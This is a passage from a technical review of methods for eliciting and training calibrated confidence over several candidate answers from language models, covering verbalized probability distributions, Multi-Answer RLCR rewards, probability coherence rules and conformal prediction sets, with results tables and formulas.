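Wang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model must give its possible answers confidences that sum to 1. They call the result a verbalized probability distribution. For open questions, the model may propose up to four answers and must always add "None of the above". The answer with the highest confidence counts as the final one. "None of the above" lets the model give the probability that all its proposed answers are wrong, which an ordinary ranked list leaves out. Multiple-choice questions don't need it, because the options already include the right answer.

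On the advertising question, the new prompt produced 60% for option I, 15% for E and 10% for H. The stated gap between the top two options fell from 60 points to 45, and a different option came second. In its reasoning, the model first gave each of the five least likely options 5%, found that the total was 115%, and cut those five to 2% each. The sum rule therefore made the model revise its numbers, but the 2% figures came from bringing the total to 100% rather than from reassessing the options.

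The researchers compared this prompt with asking for a single answer and confidence, and with asking for two guesses. They used three multiple-choice datasets (two medical, plus MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects) and two open-ended ones (HotpotQA without its source paragraphs, and MedCaseReasoning, a set of clinical cases). These are the averages for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

| Prompt | Multiple-choice ECE | Multiple-choice AUROC | Open ECE | Open AUROC | Open accuracy |
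|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one confidence | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.679 | 67.2% |
| Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.186 | 0.705 | 64.8% |
| Distribution | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.100 | 0.718 | 66.9% |

The distribution prompt improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Other models showed the same pattern on open questions. The three ECEs were 0.285, 0.242 and 0.094 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.630, 0.570 and 0.331 for Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model. Qwen3 4B improved greatly, but its confidence was still far from its accuracy.

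GPT-4.1 averaged 0.100, with 0.170 on HotpotQA and 0.030 on the clinical cases. The researchers kept only the 644 clinical cases that GPT-5 could solve, so GPT-4.1 might do worse on the harder ones they dropped.

The distribution prompt can also make an accurate model underconfident. On MedQA, GPT-4.1 was right 94.0% of the time, and its ECE was 0.053 with a single confidence and 0.073 with a distribution. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, its average confidence could be at most 6 points above its accuracy, so at least part of the 7.3-point error must come from underconfidence. When the first answer is nearly always right, requiring a distribution may lead the model to give the alternatives too much probability.

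Listing several answers also makes repeated runs more useful. On MMLU-Pro, the researchers sampled up to 16 reasoning traces per question and added up each answer's confidence across them. The distribution prompt matched the strongest rival method's best Brier score with about a sixth of the computation.

### Which part of the prompt does the work

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one at a time. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

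| Version | Open ECE | Open AUROC | Multiple-choice ECE | Multiple-choice AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.100 | 0.718 | 0.136 | 0.760 |
| No "None of the above" | 0.126 | 0.688 | not applicable | not applicable |
| No sum rule | 0.175 | 0.733 | 0.223 | 0.680 |
| No sum rule, numbers divided by their total afterwards | 0.125 | 0.674 | 0.109 | 0.750 |

Removing "None of the above" had a much larger effect on Qwen3 4B, raising its ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501. Without it, a model that can't generate the right answer has to divide 100% among wrong ones.

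The model doesn't have to do the arithmetic in the last row itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers divided each probability by the total whenever the probabilities for a question's options didn't sum to 1. In the ablation, this gave a better average ECE on multiple choice than the full prompt, but it wasn't better on every dataset. Dividing afterwards gave a better ECE on MedXpertQA, the hardest medical set (0.115 against 0.290 for the full prompt), and a worse one on MMLU-Pro (0.129 against 0.045).

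Wang and colleagues explain that on hard questions models give many options similar confidence. Dividing each confidence by the total turns five options at 60% each into five at 20% each, which is closer to the actual chance that each is correct when the model is mostly guessing. On easier questions, the same division can lower a confidence that was already about right.

Dividing also changes how answers to different questions compare. Suppose a model gives 90% to its first answer to one question and 45% to each of two alternatives. On another question it gives 80% and 20%. Dividing by the totals turns the 90% into 50% and leaves the 80% alone, so the model now looks less certain of its first answer to the first question than to the second. Sometimes that is an improvement, but on open questions it lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. Within a list, dividing keeps the order of the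 answers and the ratios between them but shrinks the gaps, from 45 points to 25 on the first question.

The researchers also looked at how GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 4B used "None of the above" on HotpotQA. When a model had low confidence in its first answer, it generally listed more alternatives and gave "None of the above" a higher probability, as it should. But that probability dropped sharply when confidence in the first answer was 30–40%. None of the calibration scores compares the probability of "None of the above" with how often the right answer was missing from the list, so its accuracy is unknown.

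### Training the distribution

Next, Wang and colleagues trained small models to write probability distributions over answers and applied the RLCR reward to the answer with the highest confidence. If the confidences don't sum to 1, the reward is −1, the same as for a wrong answer stated with certainty. They trained on MedQA for multiple choice and on HotpotQA for open questions. These are the results for Qwen3 4B after training with each kind of prompt.

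| Prompt used in training | Multiple-choice ECE | HotpotQA ECE | Clinical cases ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one confidence | 0.318 | 0.054 | 0.454 |
| Two guesses | 0.261 | 0.045 | 0.260 |
| Distribution | 0.180 | 0.029 | 0.156 |

Training had most of the effect on HotpotQA. The choice of prompt made little difference there, but it made a large difference on the clinical cases, which the model had not trained on. Training on clinical cases and testing on HotpotQA worked less well. A model trained this way to write distributions had an ECE of 0.244.

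This reward gives the model almost no incentive to get the gap right. Suppose a clot has a 60% chance of being the correct diagnosis, and the model reports 60%. The sum rule requires only that the remaining probabilities total 40%, so the model can give a heart attack 35% and "None of the above" 5%, or a heart attack 5% and "None of the above" 35%. The expected reward is the same, although the gap between the clot and the heart attack is 25 points in the first case and 55 in the second.

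In an appendix, the researchers score every probability in the distribution using the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Training improved the score slightly on all three multiple-choice sets: from 0.387 to 0.347 on MedQA, from 0.452 to 0.435 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.190 to 1.124 on MedXpertQA. Giving $k$ options equal probability always scores $1 - 1/k$, which is less than 1. So even after training, a reader would have done better on MedXpertQA, the hardest set, by treating every option as equally likely than by using the model's probabilities.

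Ties are another problem. Wang and colleagues noticed that a version of Qwen3 8B trained in this way often gave several answers in a list the same confidence, so the stated gap between them was zero and there was no clear first answer. This version was right on 24.5% of the clinical cases, compared with 27.6% after ordinary RLVR.

The method also works less well on some kinds of question. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the distribution prompt lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. The researchers attribute this to calculations leading step by step to one result, which leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Training raised accuracy to 74.0% and lowered ECE to 0.205. Each response is also longer than one that states a single confidence.

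Jhang found a different drawback in a related method, which asked models for five weighted estimates of a single claim's probability, before and after a new piece of evidence. Compared with asking for one estimate, this made extreme answers less common in all 15 set-ups tested, but in most of them the probability also moved less in response to the evidence. Asking for alternatives may therefore make a model's estimates less extreme partly by making them less responsive to evidence.

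### Which answers should add up to 100%

What the probabilities mean, and what they should add up to, depends on how the answers are related. Requiring them to sum to one is right only when no two answers can both be correct.

| Relation between answers | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only one can be right | The total is 100% with "none of the above" and at most 100% without it | Clot 50%, heart attack 30%, none of these 20% |
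| Several can be right | The total is the expected number of right answers and can exceed 100% | Ibuprofen 98%, acetaminophen 97% |
| One includes another | The narrower answer can't be more probable than the broader one, and only the broader one counts towards a total | Pneumonia 60%, bacterial pneumonia 45% |

When several answers can be right, each number is a separate forecast. The painkillers' total of 195% means that a list of these two should contain 1.95 valid answers on average. Scaling the total down to 100% would give each drug about 50%, which is too low for both. The QAMPARI experiment with lists of correct answers used separate confidences for this reason. A small gap between two answers also no longer indicates doubt. A one-point gap between ibuprofen and acetaminophen means only that they are about equally likely to be valid answers.

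Whether diagnoses exclude each other depends on the question. Only one answer can be right if the question is which single condition caused the patient's chest pain, but pneumonia and heart failure can both be right if the question is which conditions the patient has. If the prompt doesn't make clear which question is meant, the reader can't interpret the probabilities.

Overlapping answers are the easiest to misread. Suppose a list gives pneumonia 60%, bacterial pneumonia 45% and a heart attack 25%, and that the patient can't have both pneumonia and a heart attack. The numbers add up to 130%, but nothing is wrong with them. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) uses an identity that shows how to add them correctly:

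$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A)$$

Bacterial pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, so it adds nothing to the total probability. The three answers together cover 85%, leaving 15% for answers not on the list. Dividing each probability by their sum, 130%, would wrongly reduce pneumonia from 60% to 46%, and its lead over a heart attack from 35 points to 27.

The 15-point gap between the first two answers in this list is the probability that the patient has some other kind of pneumonia, so it doesn't compare rival diagnoses. If the probabilities had to sum to one, the model would have to split the list into bacterial pneumonia at 45%, a heart attack at 25%, other pneumonia at 15% and none of these at 15%. The gap between the first two answers would then be 20 points, and it would compare rival diagnoses. The size of the gap therefore depends on how finely the list divides the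 possibilities, and two lists are comparable only if they use the same divisions.

One solution is to fix the answers in advance. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) contains a clinical prompt that lists diagnoses plus "OTHER" and requires the model to give them probabilities that sum to 1, without omitting, renaming or merging any. The researchers check whether the probabilities stay stable when they repeat the prompt, reword the instructions, or reorder or replace some of the diagnoses. A fixed list makes the gaps between probabilities comparable, as long as its answers don't overlap.

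Models don't reliably follow these rules unless something forces them to. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items with three labels, only one of which could apply. When they asked about each label in a separate question, the three probabilities added up to 114% on average. They also had Qwen3.8 27B write probabilities for statements and their negations. Each pair should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by 12 percentage points on average.

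Models also have trouble with combined answers. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) describes a test in which researchers joined two rival options into one for a model that answers questions about images. On average, the model gave the combined option 11.5 points less than the total it had given the two separately. In 31% of cases, it gave the combined option at least 5 points less than the more likely of the two alone, which no consistent set of probabilities allows. The average of the two options' probabilities predicted the result better than their sum did. By that pattern, a model that gives pneumonia 40% and bronchitis 20% might give "pneumonia or bronchitis" about 30%. If a list contains grouped answers, the gaps between its probabilities could therefore be too large or too small.

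### Multi-Answer RLCR

The distribution reward of Wang and colleagues scores only the top answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward every answer on the list. Their model reasons once about several possibilities and then writes exactly $K$ answers, each with a confidence $q_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and $y_i = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

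$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

The first term counts the correct answers on the list. On its own, it is the reward for Multi-Answer RLVR, the version without confidences. If a question has only one correct answer, this term is the any-position reward described earlier. The second term is the average Brier penalty over the $K$ confidences. Suppose a model lists three answers at 50%, 30% and 10%, and only the second is correct. The first term is 1. The penalties are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25, so the reward is 0.75. When the model lists only one answer, the formula reduces to the ordinary RLCR reward.

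If answer $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[p_i - \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K} - \frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{K}\right]$$

The last part is zero only when every stated confidence, including those beside the second and third answers, equals its $p_i$. What remains rises with $p_i$, so the best list consists of the $K$ answers most likely to be correct. When each confidence equals its $p_i$, the gaps between confidences also match the gaps between the probabilities, so this reward trains the gap indirectly.

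The reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, so moving the most likely answer from first place to third, along with its confidence, doesn't change it. Puri and colleagues found that the models still treated their first answer as the most likely one and usually gave it the highest confidence.

Two further rules prevent shortcuts. A response gets no reward if any two of its answers match after simple text clean-up. Otherwise, a model could repeat a correct answer to collect its reward several times. On questions with only one correct answer, a response loses a separate reward for following the required format if its confidences add up to more than 1. They may add up to less, which leaves some probability for answers not on the list without requiring a "None of the above" entry. The total has no limit when several answers can be right.

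The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to write three answers on three kinds of question:

- DDXPlus gives a patient's symptoms and history. The key is a set of plausible diagnoses, and any of them counts as correct if the text matches exactly.
- A modified version of HotpotQA removes one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. There is still only one correct answer, but the model often can't know it.
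- MBPP consists of short programming tasks. Several different programs can be correct, and two programs count as different if their structure differs.

For comparison, they took three separate responses from a model trained with single-answer RLCR. They also asked that model to write a list of three answers, which it had not been trained to do.

| Questions | Method | Correct answers per list | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens |
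|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single-answer RLCR, three responses | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Single-answer RLCR, asked for a list | 0.49 | 0.32 | 703 |
| DDXPlus | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer RLCR, three responses | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer RLCR, asked for a list | 0.23 | 0.17 | 670 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.27 | 0.19 | 622 |
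| MBPP | Single-answer RLCR, three responses | 0.89 | 0.27 | 518 |
| MBPP | Single-answer RLCR, asked for a list | 0.92 | 0.35 | 725 |
| MBPP | Multi-Answer RLCR | 1.38 | 0.48 | 251 |

Multi-Answer RLCR found more correct answers on all three sets, with less than half the text that three separate responses needed. Separate responses often repeat the same answer, and even when their answers differ they repeat much of the same reasoning. (The exact level on DDXPlus is uncertain. For Multi-Answer RLVR, the main results give 0.79 correct answers per list, while an appendix gives 0.68 for lists of the same length.)

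On DDXPlus, the first answer from the model trained to write lists was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for single-answer RLCR. A clinician who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off with the list model. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that single-answer training still has the advantage in top-1 accuracy, although in their tests the list model was slightly ahead on HotpotQA and far ahead on programming.

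The reward may be partly responsible. Suppose one of three diagnoses is certainly right. A model that can't tell which one lists all three at 33% and gets a reward of 0.78. Working out the right answer raises the reward to 1, a gain of only 0.22. Under single-answer RLCR, it raises the expected reward from 0.11 to 1, a gain about four times as large. Once the right answer is in the list, the model therefore gains little by working out where to rank it. An extra reward for putting the correct answer first might help, but the study didn't test one.

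### How well the list's numbers match the results

Puri and colleagues measured calibration in three ways. Top-1 ECE uses only the first answer's confidence. Pooled ECE combines every answer from every list. Set ECE compares the model's implied confidence that a list contains at least one correct answer with how often the lists do.

| Questions | Method | Top-1 ECE | Pooled ECE | Set ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
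| DDXPlus | Single-answer RLCR | 0.02 | not comparable | not comparable |
| DDXPlus | Multi-Answer RLVR | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| DDXPlus | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer RLCR | 0.13 | not comparable | not comparable |
| HotpotQA | Multi-Answer RLVR | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| MBPP | Single-answer RLCR | 0.53 | not comparable | not comparable |
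| MBPP | Multi-Answer RLVR | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MBPP | Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The DDXPlus results are very good. On programming, training improved calibration, but confidences still missed the actual results by about a third.

On HotpotQA, the correct answer was on the list only 27% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have totalled far less than 100%. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make them add up to 100%, and that training didn't remove this tendency. Their rule allowed lower totals, but the model rarely tried them. Its top-1 ECE was 0.31, against 0.13 for the model that stated a single confidence.

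The tendency can't have been universal. ECE is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so if the list was right 27% of the time and the set ECE was 0.44, the average total was at most about 71%, which is still much too high.

The reward also gives the model little incentive to correct overstated probabilities. Suppose it states 45%, 35% and 20% when the true probabilities are 19%, 5% and 3%. Correcting all three would raise the expected reward by only 0.06, whereas adding a correct answer to the list would raise it by about 1. A "none of the above" option might work better, because the probabilities could still total 100% while showing that the correct answer is probably missing. Nobody seems to have combined this option with the reward for every answer.

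A model may make its probabilities total 100% even when no rule encourages it. Puri and colleagues print two sample lists from DDXPlus, where several diagnoses can be correct, and the probabilities in each list total exactly 100%. One list gives pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The answer key for that patient contains nine diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. Two samples are little evidence about the other lists, but they suggest that the model was dividing 100% among the diagnoses as if only one could be correct, rather than judging separately whether each was on the key.

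Set ECE needs a rule for turning the separate confidences into one for the whole list. When only one answer can be right, the researchers add them up. When several can be right, they use

$$q_{\text{set}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-q_i)$$

This is the chance that at least one answer is correct if each succeeds or fails independently. Three programs at 50% each would give 87.5%. But three programs written from the same reading of a task may well fail together. If they always do, the chance is only 50%, even though every confidence is correct. With the same three confidences, the true chance can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how the failures overlap. A high set ECE on MBPP could therefore come partly from the formula's assumption of independence.

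### What nobody has scored

Neither study tests the gap between the first and second answers. Wang and colleagues score the top answer in their main results and the whole distribution in one appendix. Puri and colleagues score the first answer, all the answers pooled, and the list as a whole.

Good results on all three of Puri's measures would not guarantee correct gaps between the answers' probabilities. Opposite errors in the first and second probabilities can cancel in the pooled figure, top-1 ECE leaves out the second answer, and set ECE measures only the list as a whole.

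Both research teams could run the test of the gap described earlier on outputs they already have. DDXPlus would be a good place to start because it has three confidences per list and a low error on each existing measure.

Newer work has extended the training rather than the testing. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes models that learn to write a probability for every class on items whose labels are ambiguous. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) covers models that return token probabilities over fixed options instead of writing numbers. One reward for such models draws an option $j$ at random, with the model's own probability $q_j$, and pays $y_j - q_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over the draws, the training step is

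$$\sum_j (y_j - q_j)\,\nabla q_j = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla B, \qquad\text{where}\qquad B = \sum_j (y_j - q_j)^2$$

This step reduces $B$, the Brier score over all the options. Although the reward scores only one option at a time, on average it trains the whole distribution, including every gap between probabilities. When the right option is known, a developer can minimize $B$ directly. The sampled reward is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right.

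There is also a little evidence on whether a stated gap is useful even if it isn't calibrated. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) describes a diagnostic program that decides what information to gather next. The program's first diagnosis was right 62.5% of the time when it used the first answer's confidence and its gap over the second, compared with 61.0% when it used only the ranking. The difference is small, and the researchers say they don't treat the confidences as clinical probabilities.

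## Answer sets whose length depends on the uncertainty

A model can also give one answer when it is confident and several when it isn't. The length penalties described earlier push models in this direction, but they don't control how often the shortened list still contains the right answer. Conformal prediction, a method from statistics, lets a developer pick a target such as 90%, then selects which answers to keep so that the sets contain the correct answer at least that often. It needs a score for every answer and some questions with known answers, but no further training of the model.

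### Four steps and a guarantee

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the standard recipe:

1. Choose a score that is higher when an answer fits the question less well. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the answer.
2. Take $n$ held-out questions with known answers and compute the score of each correct answer.
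3. Sort these scores and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If $C(X)$ is the set for a new question $X$ with correct answer $Y$, then

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose there are 99 held-out questions and the target is 90%, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when sorted with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold.

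If the threshold is 0.82, the method keeps every answer with a probability of at least 18%. The table shows the resulting sets for the three distributions used earlier and for twelve equally likely diagnoses.

| Distribution | Answers kept | Their total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) | 1 | 94% |
| Intermediate (0.50, 0.20, 0.17, 0.13) | 2 | 70% |
| Flat (0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23) | 4 | 100% |
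| Twelve answers at 8.3% each | 0 | 0% |

The length now separates the peaked case from the flat one. But the 90% target is an average over questions, and the last column shows that some sets fall well short of it. A method that covers 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones meets a 90% target if four fifths of the questions are easy. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), the only way to guarantee coverage for every individual question without assumptions about the data is to return every possible answer.

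The average is also over the choice of held-out questions, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. With only 99 of them, one batch could easily give a threshold that covers 87% of new questions and another a threshold that covers 93%. The new questions must also resemble the held-out ones, so a threshold set on exam questions carries no guarantee for questions about patients in a clinic.

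The empty set in the last row is awkward, because the method returns nothing when the model is most unsure. Adaptive prediction sets, a method from 2020, avoid this by using a different score. An answer's score is the total probability of all the answers ranked above it, plus a random fraction of that answer's own probability. If that fraction is one half and the threshold is 0.9, the four distributions give sets of 1, 3, 4 and 11 answers.

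The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. If a developer gave random scores to the four options of each multiple-choice question, the sets would still contain the right option 90% of the time, but they would include 3.6 options on average, and their length would vary at random. A short set is therefore evidence of low uncertainty only if the scores are informative.

### Why an order isn't enough

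A developer who has only ranked lists could use the position of the correct answer as the score. Suppose the correct answer is first on 70% of the held-out questions, among the first two on 82%, the first three on 88% and the first four on 93%. To reach 90%, the method has to keep four answers for every question, including the peaked and flat cases.

Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, prove a slightly more general result. Let $A_r$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is among the first $r$, and let $k$ be the smallest number for which $A_k$ reaches the target. If the score uses only the rank, with random tie-breaking to hit the target exactly, every set has either $k$ or $k-1$ answers. It has $k$ with probability

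$$\frac{1-\alpha-A_{k-1}}{A_k-A_{k-1}}$$

In the example, this is 0.02/0.05, so 40% of the sets have four answers and the rest have three. The choice is random, so the difference in length carries no information about the question. *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) makes the difference more informative by keeping the last answer only if its predicted probability is high enough, but the length can still change by only one.

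Rank-only sets can be shorter when the small probabilities are unreliable, because they ignore those probabilities, though every image then gets about the same number of categories. Huang and colleagues tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. For one image classifier, adaptive prediction sets averaged 88.18 categories, and replacing the probabilities with ranks cut the average to 6.33 at the same target. The classifier gave tiny probabilities to hundreds of categories, so the running total rose slowly and the adaptive sets included many of them.

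Huang and colleagues call this a shortcoming, because easy images get longer sets than they need. Their remedy restores just one number, the highest probability. With $p_1$ for that probability, $u$ for a random fraction and $\lambda$ for a fixed step, the answer in position $r$ has the score

$$s_1 = u\,p_1, \qquad s_r = p_1 + (r-2+u)\lambda \quad \text{for } r \ge 2$$

A confident first answer raises the scores of all the alternatives, which pushes them out of the set. With $u = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a threshold of 0.6, the peaked, intermediate and flat distributions give sets of one, two and four answers. On ImageNet, at a target of 90%, the average set had 2.98 categories, compared with 20.95 under adaptive prediction sets.

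A single probability, $p_1$, is apparently enough to make the length of the answer set vary usefully, at least for image classifiers. But the length then depends only on $p_1$. A distribution of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 would get the same two-answer set as the intermediate distribution, although its first two answers are 1 percentage point apart rather than 30.

### When the right answer may never come up

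All of this assumes the method can score every possible answer. With free text, it can score only the answers the model produces, and the correct one may not be among them.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method by calibrating the sampling itself. The procedure draws one response at a time and adds it to the set unless it is too similar to an earlier one or the model gives it too low a probability. It stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The held-out questions determine all three cut-offs. The guarantee is also stricter than the usual one. For at least 95% of random draws of the held-out questions, the sets contain an acceptable answer at least as often as the target requires.

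They explain the stopping rule with a deliberately unrealistic example. If every response had the same known chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others, the number of responses needed for an error rate of $\epsilon$ would be

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

A 10% error rate requires 3 responses when $p$ is 60% and 11 when it is 20%. Real responses are not independent, since models tend to repeat their mistakes.

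The researchers tried the method on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, with at most 20 responses per question. Average error rates stayed within the target on all three. On the trivia questions, sets based on the model's probabilities were less than half the size of sets based only on counting responses (averaged over the achievable targets). Like a rank, a count of responses doesn't measure how likely any of them is.

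The limit of 20 responses also restricts which coverage targets are possible. If none of the 20 is right on 15% of questions, no rule for choosing among them can cover more than 85%, so the error rate is at least 15%. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate this minimum error rate from the held-out questions before setting a threshold. They tested five open models on six sets of questions, with 20 responses per question. Coverage stayed close to the target or above it when the permitted error rate was above the minimum, and typically fell short when the permitted rate was below it. Drawing more responses lowered the minimum, but by less and less.

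In that study, a response generally counted as correct if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that such loose criteria can accept incomplete or misleading responses, which weakens the link between the guarantee and the truth. A clinician would therefore want to know what counted as correct when the 90% was calculated. A smaller problem is that different wordings of one answer can lengthen a set and make the model seem more uncertain than it is. Li and colleagues found that merging near-identical responses consistently shortened the sets.

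### An entry for everything else

Another way past the floor is to indicate in the set that the correct answer may be missing. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds an "everything else" label, which stands for every answer the model didn't produce. The method needs only sampled answers, and uses how often each one appears in place of token probabilities.

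To decide when the label is needed, they use an old statistical estimate, the Good–Turing estimator. If $t$ samples contain $N_1$ answers that appear exactly once, the estimated probability of all the unseen answers is

$$\frac{N_1}{t}$$

If ten samples give a clot five times, a heart attack three times, and pneumonia and pericarditis once each, the estimated probability of unseen answers is 20%. Many one-off answers suggest that others have yet to appear. A similar formula, $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers seen exactly twice, estimates how much one more sample would reduce the unseen probability, so the method can use its samples on the questions where they help most.

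The missing mass estimate measures how likely the model is to give an answer it hasn't given yet, though a reader might take it to mean the chance that the correct answer is missing. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis ten times, the estimate is zero. The overall guarantee still holds despite such mistakes because the threshold is set using known correct answers, but the set for that patient would be short and leave out the correct diagnosis.

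The table compares the method with conformal language modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen. Noorani and colleagues added the "everything else" label to both older methods, which were not designed for it. A set counts as covering the answer if it contains either the correct answer or the label. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of sets without the label that missed the correct answer.

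| Questions (target) | Method | Coverage | Sets with the label | Errors among the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes (60%) | Conformal language modeling | 58% | 40% | 70% |
| Geometric shapes (60%) | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 52% |
| Geometric shapes (60%) | Noorani and colleagues | 61% | 7% | 42% |
| School mathematics (95%) | Conformal language modeling | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| School mathematics (95%) | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 18% |
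| School mathematics (95%) | Noorani and colleagues | 95% | 16% | 6% |
| Dates (70%) | Conformal language modeling | 68% | 32% | 47% |
| Dates (70%) | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 45% |
| Dates (70%) | Noorani and colleagues | 71% | 25% | 39% |

The new method uses the label far less often. The tests are small, with 250 to 300 questions of each kind, and the share of sets with the label varies a lot between random splits (16% give or take 14 points for school mathematics). The last column seems to me more useful for a reader, because a set that includes "everything else" can't be wrong. With conformal language modeling and a 95% target on school mathematics, nearly a quarter of the fully named sets lacked the right answer.

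*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) presents a method that predicts how many samples the model will need for each question before drawing any, and declines to answer when that number is over the budget. The paper reports that the method declines less often than conformal language modeling, with sets of competitive size.

### Frequencies in place of token probabilities

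*Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025) compares the two kinds of score directly on multiple-choice questions. Yang and Liu drew 20 answers per question from six small open models and computed the entropy of the answers, once from their frequencies and once from the token probabilities. They then checked how well each entropy separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong.

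| Questions | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

Yang and Liu conclude that frequencies generally do better than token probabilities, but the differences are about one point at most. The two should perform about equally here, because the models answered with a single token sampled at a temperature of 1, so the frequencies are noisy estimates of the token probabilities. The experiment is reassuring for developers who can't see token probabilities, but it doesn't cover models that reason before answering, where the two can differ greatly.

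The sets met their targets on average in all eight subjects tested, and more accurate models needed fewer answers per set. Frequencies work poorly, though, when the correct option is missing from all 20 samples on more than 10% of the held-out questions. A 90% target then pushes the threshold to its maximum, so every set includes every option.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, average an answer's frequency with a signal from inside the model. The signal measures how much seeing the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer's words, summed over the network's layers. On MMLU-Pro, with permitted error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the actual rates averaged 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7% over five models.

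They also took the held-out questions from one subject and the new ones from another, which breaks the condition behind the guarantee. Their method had an error rate of 11.9% and an average set of 1.80 answers, compared with 14.4% and 2.17 for SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method. The better score helped, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, and the researchers don't claim it does.

Their results are also relevant to whether reliability varies with set length. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5 7B with a permitted error rate of 30%, and its last column summarizes the error rates at each set size.

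| Questions | Overall error rate | Average set size | Error rate by set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 22.6% | 1.63 | 30.8% |
| TriviaQA | 19.2% | 1.98 | 30.1% |
| CoQA | 22.6% | 2.09 | 34.0% |

The overall error rates were well within the limit, but sets of some sizes were wrong more than 30% of the time. Some of these high rates may be noise from sizes that rarely occur.

### What the length leaves out

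Return to the first example, where the method keeps every answer with a probability of at least 18%. If it keeps $K$ answers and $K$ is at least 2, the gap between the first and second can be anything from zero to

$$1 - 0.18K$$

The gap between the top two answers can be at most 64 points for a set of two and 28 for a set of four. As with a fixed penalty per item in training, a long set rules out a large gap, but the gap can still be small when the set is short. Even a set of one can come from either the peaked distribution or six answers at 19%, 17%, 17%, 16%, 16% and 15%, where the gap is 2 points.

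The cumulative score is more informative when the set contains only one answer. With the fraction fixed at one half and a threshold of 0.9, a single answer means the model's first probability is above 80% and the gap is more than 60 points. But for a set of two, the gap can be anywhere from zero to almost 90 points.

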